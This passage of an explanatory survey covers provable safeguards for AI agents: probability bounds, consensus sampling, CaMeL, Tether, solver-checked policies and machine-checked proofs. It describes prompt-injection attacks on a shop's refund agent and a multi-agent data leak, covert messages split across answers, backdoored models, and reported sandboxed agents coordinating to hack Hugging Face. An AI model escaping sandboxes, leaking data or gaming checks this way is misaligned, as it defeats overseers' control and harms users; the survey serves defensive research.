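A stricter test uses the largest bound for any text in the forbidden collection. Getting this below 10⁻⁵ for the medical system meant rejecting 15% of acceptable answers. The false rejection rate is higher even though this limit is looser than 10⁻¹⁰, because the limit has to hold for every text instead of 95% of them.

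Emde and colleagues also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about medical research. They count a question as correct only if the main model chooses the right option and the rule accepts the benchmark's own written answer.

| Largest bound for any forbidden test text | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No rule | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

This scoring doesn't test whether the rule would accept the model's own answers. In a separate test on the model's answers to prompts from both collections, the rule still separated permitted from forbidden topics well.

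More attempts reduce the number of refusals. If the rule rejects 10% of the model's answers to a certain question, three attempts cut the chance of a refusal to 0.1%, while the bound only triples. Extra attempts don't help if the rule rejects every answer to a question.

### From one forbidden text to all of them

The certificate limits the probability of each forbidden text, but a company wants to limit the probability of producing any of them, which can be much higher. For example, instructions with 40 places where either of two words would do have 2⁴⁰ versions, or about 10¹². If each version has a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, the bounds add up to about 100, which doesn't limit the total probability because no probability can exceed 1.

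Emde and colleagues accept that adding up the bounds for all forbidden texts is impractical, because there are too many texts and nobody can describe the set precisely. Instead, they use the largest bound in a finite collection of examples. They also suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for a company that gets ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so that bound is low enough if there is only one forbidden text. But with 10,000 forbidden texts at 10⁻⁹ each, the bounds would together allow over 3,000 forbidden answers a year.

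A different threshold gives a limit for the whole set. Let F be the set of forbidden texts, and G(F) the probability that the guide model writes any of them. Suppose the software accepts an answer when log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) is at most a constant K, whatever the answer's length. The same proof gives M(y|x) ≤ 2ᴷ × T × G(y) for each text. Since the factor in front is now the same for all texts, adding up over F gives

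M(F|x) ≤ 2ᴷ × T × G(F).

With K = 20 bits, one attempt and G(F) = 10⁻¹², the chance of any forbidden answer is at most about 10⁻⁶ for every prompt. Someone who sends 1,000 prompts has at most about a 0.1% chance of getting one.

With the original rule, the factor depends on the answer's length. For 100-token answers and k = 2, it is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, so G(F) would have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the limit to be less than 1.

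A company can also measure G(F). The guide model has no prompt, so an attacker can't change how often it writes forbidden text. The company can draw samples from G and apply the 3/n rule without worrying that future inputs will differ from the sample. Three billion samples without a forbidden text would show, with 95% confidence, that G(F) is at most 10⁻⁹. With K = 10, the factor is 1,024, so the limit is again about 10⁻⁶ for every prompt. The remaining difficulty is that a grader must reliably recognise forbidden texts among three billion samples.

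A constant threshold makes long answers harder to accept. If L gives each token of a good reply twice the probability that G does, a reply of more than 20 tokens exceeds K = 20. Details copied from the prompt also raise the ratio. G doesn't take the prompt as input, so it gives the customer's eight-digit order number a probability of about 10⁻⁸, while L copies it almost with certainty. The number alone adds nearly 27 bits to the log ratio, which is more than K allows. The shop could have L write a placeholder and let ordinary software insert the number afterwards.

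### What the guide model cannot judge

Because G's input doesn't include the prompt, the rule can't check whether an answer fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a user asking a tax chatbot how often to shower. The rule may accept the answer "Once a year" because it is a normal answer to tax questions. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answer, so that G's input would include the word "shower".

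This is also why VALID can't make the shop's agent decide refunds correctly, though it can keep the agent from giving tax advice. A guide model that learned from past replies would give a high probability to "We have approved your refund", because honest customers often receive that message. The rule would therefore accept it in reply to the forged note too.

A small guide model may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Emde and colleagues therefore expect VALID to keep a model on topic but not to align it with human values. They also consider an attacker who gets L to begin its answer with odd characters that raise G's probabilities. The theorem still holds, because G(y) covers the whole answer, including those characters. But a bound measured on ordinary forbidden texts may not apply to forbidden texts that begin with such characters.

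The company also has to train the guide model and run it on every answer. In the experiments, the guide model was about 18 to 60 times smaller than the main model, so running it added little computation.

### The origin in copyright protection

VALID adapts a method that Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed to keep models from copying their training data. Their standard of comparison is a safe model, trained without access to a particular copyrighted work C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every such work C and every output y,

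p(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(y|x).

Adding up the limits for all texts similar to C gives the same kind of limit for the whole set. So if the safe model would almost never produce something like C by accident, p is also unlikely to do so.

One way to build such a model is to split the training data in two, so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each text the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one. Suppose each model outputs a different memorised work half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution they share. Neither model ever outputs the other's memorised work, so the smaller probability is zero for both works and the combined model never outputs either. Every other text becomes twice as likely as it was under either model, so k is 1.

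For long texts, nobody can compute the rescaling exactly, because it involves every possible text. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) also mentions this difficulty. Vyas and colleagues therefore offer a second method, which samples from an ordinary model until it accepts an output. It rejects any output that the ordinary model makes more than 2ᵏ times as likely as at least one of the safe models does. If it accepts a share ν of outputs for a given prompt, the factor in the bound becomes 2ᵏ/ν, which can be very large for an unusual prompt. VALID stops after T attempts, so its factor doesn't depend on the prompt.

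The safe model does see the prompt, so if a user includes a text and asks for a copy, the safe model will print it, and the definition allows p to do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable, since pasting a text into a word processor doesn't make the word processor an infringer. For jailbreaks, this would be a serious gap, because a prompt that works on the main model might also work on the safe model. Hiding the prompt from the guide model closes this gap but also causes the mistake with the shower.

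Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still enable word-for-word copying. The definition's limit of k bits applies to each prompt separately, so each answer can reveal up to k bits of the training data. For any k above zero, Cohen constructs models that meet the definition but let a user recover the whole dataset by asking enough questions.

The limit on F has a similar weakness. With K = 20, each answer can carry about 20 bits that the guide model wouldn't have produced, so a model that shares a code with a user could send them a 1,000-bit message in about 50 harmless-looking answers. This is the splitting problem that Glukhov and colleagues described for checkers that evaluate one answer at a time.

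### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the guide model with a group of k models, some of which may be malicious. It addresses harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. The user assumes that at least s of the k models are safe but doesn't need to know which.

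1. The software picks one of the k models at random and has it write an answer y.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. It accepts y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it declines to answer.

With three models, two of them safe, the software always accepts an answer if all three give it the same probability. If the third model is malicious and gives its own answer a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, while the other two give it 10⁻²⁰, the software accepts it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

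For any set U of unsafe answers, the guarantee is

chance of an answer in U ≤ R × average chance for the s safest models.

The proof resembles the one for VALID. The chance that a round produces and accepts y equals the average of the s smallest probabilities for y, which can't exceed the average probability that the s safest models give y. Summing this inequality over the outputs in U and over R rounds gives the bound. If the two safe models each have a 10⁻⁹ chance of giving an unsafe answer to some prompt, the chance of returning an unsafe answer within ten rounds is at most 10⁻⁸, whatever probabilities the third model assigns.

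The inequality holds for every prompt, but its right-hand side depends on the prompt. If a forged note makes both safe models 30% likely to approve a refund wrongly, the bound for ten rounds is 300%, which is useless. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, where someone has secretly trained one model to misbehave when the prompt contains a certain phrase, than against jailbreaks, which often work on many models.

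### Overlap and abstention

Consensus sampling gives an answer only if the safe models tend to give the same answers. Their overlap is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives to that answer. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is 35% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 50.

Models' outputs usually overlap far less on long texts. Suppose a text has 1,000 places where either of two words would do. One model picks the first word 60% of the time and the other picks it 40%, independently at each place. Although the models are very similar, their overlap is less than two in ten billion. If the third model never writes anything the other two would write, the software needs about ten billion rounds to have a better than even chance of accepting an answer. The safety bound grows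 in proportion to the number of rounds, which would make it about ten billion times weaker.

Short answers from a fixed list work much better. Suppose constrained decoding limits each model to "refund", "replace" or "refuse". If one safe model gives these answers probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, and the other gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, their overlap is 95%. With five rounds, the software then abstains at most 4% of the time.

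Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on images. For each of 30 prompts, they used two ordinary copies of an image model and a third source that hid a 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, though with only 30 trials the true rate could still be as high as 12%. The method abstained for 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

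Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy. The malicious source gave its own picture a probability of 1, which made it easy to spot. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. For complete overlap, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, which is roughly what they found. Abstentions would be more frequent with two separately trained models.

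### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which always gives an answer. The software keeps the answers it rejects. If all R rounds fail, it takes the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the probabilities from the less cautious models, which are those that give that answer the highest probabilities, and it returns the answer with the largest total.

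Let Z be the chance that a single round accepts an answer. The new bound is

R × average chance for the safe models + (1 − Z)ᴿ × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that the fallback answer is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But if Z is one in ten billion, as it can be for long texts, (1 − Z)ᴿ is still almost 1 after 100 rounds. The bound is then roughly ρ, for which the paper proves no useful limit. So the guarantee is weakest where the original method would abstain.

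The experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the probabilities of real ones, and measured how often the final answer came from a safe model. The last column of the table gives the share of final answers that did not.

| Setting | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
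| | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half the models unsafe | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

A given answer from the reliable version is more likely to come from a safe model, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* presents this as a large gain in safety. But the reliable version also answers requests that the original would decline, so it returns more answers from unsafe models in every setting, and about twice as many in two of them. If the shop's employees can handle the declined requests, abstaining is safer.

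## Limits on what an agent can do

Whatever text a model writes, an agent can only cause damage through its tools. Engineers can therefore drop every assumption about the model and control which actions take effect. If A is the set of permitted actions, the guarantee is:

for every sequence of model outputs, every action that takes effect is in A.

This includes the sequences an attacker would choose, so the guarantee has to hold even if the attacker controls the model completely through a forged note. The cap on refunds is a guarantee of this kind.

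### Permissions and sandboxes

The simplest way to shrink A is to remove tools. If the shop's agent has no tool for opening web pages, no email can make it open one. An agent that writes and runs programs needs a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses those programs can reach.

In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software for agents, a supervisor outside the agent's workload checks each outgoing request. According to NVIDIA, it can let an agent read from a service while blocking writes to it. It also keeps passwords and keys away from the agent and adds them to a request only after the request passes the checks. The shop's agent couldn't reveal the payment service's key, because it wouldn't have it. But a forged note could still get the agent to make a wrong payment that the checks allow.

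Lists of permitted actions also miss harm that takes several steps. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a confidential inventory and may upload a status report to an outside site. The agent copies the inventory over the report and then uploads the report. Checking each action separately against the list allows both steps, because the upload command is the same whatever the file contains. To stop the leak, the software has to track where data came from.

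### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks the origin of data to defend against indirect prompt injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its design. For the shop, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's command, "process the next email", and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
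2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable, and the planning model never sees the text.
3. When the plan needs a fact from the email, such as the order number, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their labels.
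5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the shop's policies. These are Python functions that receive the tool call and the labels of its arguments, and return "allow" or "deny".

Suppose the plan extracts an order number and a reason, looks up the order, and refunds it if the reason is "broken" and the order is less than 60 days old. A forged note that says to approve all pending refunds can't add any refunds, because the plan contains only one. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the plan runs but can't create a new one. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity.

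The note can still change the values that go into the plan, for example by making the second model return another customer's order number. Policies on the labels deal with this. One of the rules in *CaMeLoT* is

always (send_money → not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted)),

where "tainted" means derived from untrusted data. If labels carry over through look-ups, this rule would block every refund in the shop, because the agent finds the card and the amount using an order number from the email. The shop would need an exception, such as trusting the record if the order belongs to the account that sent the email.

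*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against agents with tools, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest. The design causes some loss because the planning model has to choose the steps without reading the email. If a customer asks for the mug in a different colour and the plan has no step for that, the agent can't add one.

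### CaMeL with several agents

The guarantee can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three: an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database, and an agent that sends messages. They asked the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose planning model treats requests as trusted. That agent added a step to its plan and emailed the data out.

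Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. They compared three setups on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Securing each agent separately worked almost as well on these attacks. The main argument for the fix is the constructed attack, which an attacker who knows the system could repeat. Multi-CaMeL also completes fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. All these agents ran without policies on labels, so the figures measure the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

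*CaMeLoT* also extends CaMeL, by checking the plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and steps, and a program called a model checker tests every path against temporal-logic rules. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The model checker assumes a loop may stop after any number of rounds, so it covers every possible run of the loop but sometimes rejects a safe plan.

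Because the whole plan is available in advance, this check can include liveness properties, which a runtime monitor can't enforce. For example, it can reject a plan in which some path ends without a reply to the customer. But the check can't prevent the email service from failing when the agent tries to send the reply.

### How a solver checks a policy

All these methods depend on policies, which can contain mistakes. Testing a policy on examples may miss a request that it wrongly allows. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) adds that an AI agent that writes policies may fit them to the existing tests, leaving policies that fail in production. Google addresses this with a tool that uses the Z3 solver to prove properties of policies.

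A solver of this type takes a formula and looks for values that make it true. It returns "satisfiable" and the values, or "unsatisfiable", which means no such values exist. To check a policy, engineers use the solver to look for an action that is both permitted and forbidden.

For a refund request, let p be the price of the order, t the total already refunded and a the amount requested. Suppose the shop's policy has two rules, either of which is enough to allow a refund:

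- The customer passed the identity check, and t + a ≤ p.
- The warehouse received the returned item, and a ≤ p.

The shop wants to rule out refunds that exceed the price in total, so it asks for values with

0 ≤ t ≤ p, a > 0, (rule 1 or rule 2), and t + a > p.

The solver might find p = 20, t = 20, a = 20, with the item returned. This means a customer who has already had a full refund can send the mug back and get a second refund. The shop changes the second rule to t + a ≤ p and runs the solver again. Now both rules require t + a ≤ p, while the last condition requires t + a > p, so the formula is unsatisfiable for every price and every amount.

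It also covers any number of refunds by induction, because the total starts at zero and no permitted refund takes it above the price p. But this assumes that p stays the same. If the agent also has permission to edit order records, it could raise the price from $20 to $500 and then refund $500 without breaking any rule.

To find such paths, the shop adds a variable c for the amount the customer actually paid and defines a safe state as one where p = c and t ≤ c. It then queries the solver for any permitted action that leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, and the solver returns the price edit. Once the shop removes that permission, the query is unsatisfiable, so no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can refund more than the customer paid.

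NVIDIA built a policy prover for OpenShell, also based on Z3. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, presents it as a way to reason about permission changes in long-running agents. When an OpenShell agent runs into a restriction, it can propose a change to its own policy, and a person has to approve it, NVIDIA explains. A containment query can help that person by asking for an action that the new policy allows and the old one doesn't:

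new(x) and not old(x).

Suppose the shop's agent may only read from the courier's tracking site, and it proposes a rule that allows any request to that site. The solver looks for a request that the new rule would allow and the current rules don't. Here it would return a request that uploads data, which the person reviewing the rule might have overlooked. If no such request exists, the change grants nothing new. According to Sistla and colleagues, OpenShell's containment checks concern single actions, so they wouldn't find the two-step path through the price edit.

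Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that perfectly compares arbitrary programs, but a policy language can be simple enough for an algorithm to compare any two policies written in it. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable policy comparison as one reason for adopting Cedar, an open policy language.

### Tether

CaMeL requires each tool's effects to be known, which is hard when the tool is a command line that can run any program. Tether determines the effects of each command by running it in a disposable layer over the file system, recording the program's requests to the operating system and holding back its network traffic. It then translates what happened into a list of actions, each belonging to one of 11 kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits every action on the list, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic.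 Otherwise it discards both.

Policies consist of rules about these actions and the labels on files. A simplified rule is:

on upload(file, host): if label(file) ≤ Public then allow, else deny.

The benchmark policy has four levels of confidentiality, from Public to Secret, and a separate label for whether data is trusted. The agent's own working memory also has a label, because anything it has read may influence what it writes. The main updates are roughly:

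- Reading a file raises the agent's label to at least that of the file.
- Writing to a file raises the file's label to at least that of the agent.
- Copying a file gives the copy the label of the original and leaves the agent's label unchanged.

In the inventory example, the copy makes the report Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. The rule would also work if the agent passed the inventory through 50 temporary files, because each copy gets the label.

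Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program can check proofs. They proved four general properties, including that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial and that a blocked action leaves all labels unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their experiments, for every starting state and any number of actions. These include that Secret data never reaches an outside host and that the agent can't gain administrator rights after reading untrusted data. They used a language model to write the proofs about the 24-rule policy, which is safe because Lean rejects wrong proofs.

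The proofs are about the list of actions and assume that Tether produced the right list. Its trusted base includes the translation into this list, the operating system, the sandbox, the network proxy and Lean itself. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an AI agent that tried to get past it. The agent succeeded 40% of the time against an early version, which had gaps such as failing to account for hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, the agent no longer succeeded.

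They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding and system administration, and compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model approves or blocks commands:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy as text | 89.2% | 3.5% |

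The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28% of runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other depend on what the content means, which no formal monitor can judge. Many other runs use databases or background processes, which Tether can block but can't yet follow. The researchers also refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones, so the false rejection rate could be higher on new tasks.

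Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task hadn't called for. Another 17 came from broad searches that happened to open secret files. Tether assumes that a program uses everything it opens, which avoids missing data flows but blocks some harmless work. The tracing tool also slowed the experiments significantly, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one. Web traffic is a practical gap, because Tether can read encrypted requests only when they go to the simulated sites in its experiments.

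### Skills that stay within declared capabilities

A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular job. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes that each skill declare its capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and come with a proof that it uses no others. The proof has three parts:

- A program analyses the scripts without running them and lists every effect they could have. If a script contains a construct that can run arbitrary code, the analysis assumes it could do anything.
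- The software that carries out the model's tool calls accepts only calls that use declared capabilities.
- A solver or an exhaustive search looks for a sequence of actions, up to some length, that changes something without a matching approved entry in the log.

The agent's software would repeat these checks when it loads the skill, so it wouldn't have to trust the skill's author.

Metere only sketches the proofs, and the released software does less than they assume. The theorem about scripts requires an analysis that never misses an effect, but the software searches the code for known patterns, so a script that reaches the network in an unlisted way could pass. The exhaustive search is practical for short sequences. With ten capabilities and eight actions, there are 11⁸ sequences, or about 210 million. Metere puts the typical length at about 100 actions, which would give about 10¹⁰⁴ sequences.

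The definition of containment also covers requests that the software denied, so a model could violate it just by requesting an undeclared capability. Nothing in the proposal prevents such requests, so the argument works only for actions that take effect. Even then, containment restricts only which kinds of capability a skill uses. A skill that declares network access could send the shop's customer list anywhere and still satisfy containment.

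### Harm within the rules

A permitted action can still do harm. Tether doesn't stop an agent from putting malicious code into a file it has permission to edit, and the shop's agent can't use any rule about amounts or data labels to determine whether a mug is really broken.

Someone also has to write the policy. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. A solver can check that a policy rules out an outcome only if someone thought to ask about it. The shop's first query missed the price edit because it covered only refunds.

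Data can also leak through actions that look harmless. Suppose the agent may look up eight-digit tracking numbers on the courier's site, and an attacker can read the site's logs. The agent can then leak a 16-digit card number in two look-ups, even though it only reads from the site. Labels can catch this if the policy blocks outside requests once the agent has read the card number. It is harder to stop an agent that reveals one digit at a time through how long it waits before answering a customer's emails. Tether can't fully rule out leaks in which the secret affects only which actions happen, because doing so requires comparing several possible runs, and a monitor has access to only one.

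All these guarantees also hold only if the agent can't get around the software that enforces them. Tether's threat model excludes escapes from the sandbox. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to a summary with the same title by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used the board although they were in separate sandboxes.

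The shop can depend less on the sandbox by enforcing the most important limits outside it. If the payment service runs on a separate machine and checks the cap itself, an agent that escapes its sandbox still can't exceed the cap unless it also breaks into the payment service or changes the payment records the service relies on.

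## Proofs about the work a model produces

Even an unverified language model could write the few lines of code that cap refunds in the payment service, if the shop accepts the code only with a proof that it meets the specification. A proof checker, which is a small ordinary program, checks whether the proof is valid. The shop then needs no guarantee about the model, because the proof covers every input the code can receive.

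### A refund function and its proof

Suppose the shop wants a function that takes the price p of an order, the total t already refunded and the amount a requested, all in whole dollars, and returns the amount r to pay out. An employee writes the specification. For all p, t and a with t ≤ p,

r ≤ a, and t + r ≤ p, and (r = a or t + r = p).

The function must never pay more than the request or exceed the cap, and it must pay as much as those two limits allow. Without the last condition, a function that always returned zero would pass.

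The model writes "if t + a ≤ p, return a; otherwise return p − t", along with a proof in two cases. If t + a ≤ p, then r = a, and all the conditions hold. Otherwise t + a is more than p, so r = p − t is less than a, and t + r = p.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that each step follows from a fixed rule of logic. It must also confirm that the model proved the employee's specification and not an easier one, with no gaps or added assumptions. If the model had written "return the smaller of a and p", it would have to prove that t + p ≤ p when p is the smaller, which is false once the shop has refunded anything. No valid proof exists, so the checker would reject every attempt.

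A forged note could make the model write a bad function, but it couldn't make the checker accept that function. The note could do damage if the model also wrote the specification, so someone else has to write it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code. The drawback is that the shop also has to reject correct code when the model can't find a proof.

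The work can also be a mathematical argument. Anthropic's model Claude produced the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, on a platform that DAPLab (2026) describes. The proof is 13 million lines long, but the theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Mathematicians can check that statement themselves and use the checker to verify the proof.

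Checkers can have bugs too. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for proofs about the small programs that extend the Linux kernel, and its designers proved the checker sound. They fed about 64 million deliberately altered proof files to Keel and to BCF's checker, which has no such proof. They found five bugs in BCF's checker, while Keel never crashed or hung.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

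Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) applies this method to software that people already use. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude contributed only the proofs and some repairs.

Writing a specification for each library would have taken a lot of expert work. Anthropic and Theorem instead reused tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of random inputs. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how a harness becomes a theorem:

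1. The library and its harness are compiled into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple instruction set. For code in C and C++, added checks turn memory errors into crashes.
2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem. It states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check.
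3. Claude writes a proof in the language Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library. The software generates a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude proves that one.

Claude could have made the proofs easy by changing a library to do almost nothing. To discourage this, the scoring penalised repairs and gave credit for proving which inputs a repair affects. The developers also logged and audited every repair.

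The project covered 239 harnesses. As with the sorting routine, the huge number of possible inputs did not prevent a proof. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026).

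For comparison, experts spent roughly 20 person-years verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The new proofs need almost no human review, but generating them takes a lot of computation, and Lim and colleagues say the method still needs to use fewer tokens.

Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to produce.

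The proofs cover single-threaded programs on RISC-V that have every library they need built in. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to a different standard library, glibc. The proofs therefore don't cover the compiled code on most people's computers.

Other groups have started work on those processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof for a complete program on x86 with glibc. One text-comparison routine that runs during start-up has 316 instructions on x86, compared with 14 in the simpler RISC-V version. The proof assumes one specific processor and allows the program to crash during start-up.

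*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of ARM code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

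### Valid proofs that miss the purpose

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), published three weeks before Anthropic's study, sets out the main objection to proofs of this kind. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the formal verification company Runtime Verification, are glad that language models find bugs this way. But they point out that a checker can't verify that the mathematical model matches the real program, or that the specification describes what people want.

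The refund function has the first problem. Its proof is valid for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. Suppose the payment service stores each amount in 8 bits, so that numbers above 255 start again from 0. For an order of $100 with $60 already refunded, someone requests $200. The sum t + a should be 260, but the computer gets 4. Since 4 is less than 100, the function pays out the $200. Real payment systems use larger numbers, which makes the failure rarer but doesn't rule it out.

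Anthropic and Theorem avoid this mismatch by working with the compiled code and a model of the processor in which numbers wrap around. With that model, nobody could prove the refund specification for this function. But their theorem is about crashes, so a function that mistakenly pays $200 without crashing would still pass unless the harness also checked the amounts.

The mismatch can be much larger when a language model writes the mathematical description of a program. Tolmach and Klaus report a test in which Claude had to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across leading models, such descriptions scored almost 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code.

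A specification can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. In one test, researchers gave a model the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" to translate into formal logic. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation required x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement was provable.

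In an example Lim and colleagues constructed for the fuzz harnesses, a small library reads data from a file in pieces. The library should cap each request at the number of bytes remaining, but it mistakenly caps it at the size of the whole file. With a 64-byte file, a program that reads 40 bytes twice gets 16 bytes from beyond the end, which could contain a password. The harness opens the file, reads once and closes it. A single read always stays within the file, so the theorem about the harness is true and provable even though the library has the bug.

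They propose harnesses that turn the input bytes into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow, so that one proof would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. Proving them is harder, because the proof must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and the state the library keeps between them.

People still have to review the specifications. In the Signal project, 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is only 0.4% of the total, but 26,000 lines can still contain many mistakes. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* similarly found that most of the human work went into writing statements and definitions, with dozens of rounds of review.

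The rest of the trusted base can fail as well. A programmer who fuzzed a verified compression program found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, whose correctness the proof assumed. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved. For the 123 libraries, the claim would be that 239 test programs don't crash on inputs below 64 MB, within a model of RISC-V and Linux.

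### Proofs about the physical world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed requiring proofs about what AI systems do in the physical world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

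The car from the Simplex example brakes 27 metres from an obstacle, because in its world model it stops within 25. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 4 metres per second squared, half the rate in the model, it needs 50 metres. If the speedometer shows 20 metres per second when the car is doing 22, it needs about 30 metres even on a dry road. In both cases the car crashes, although the proof about the world model is valid.

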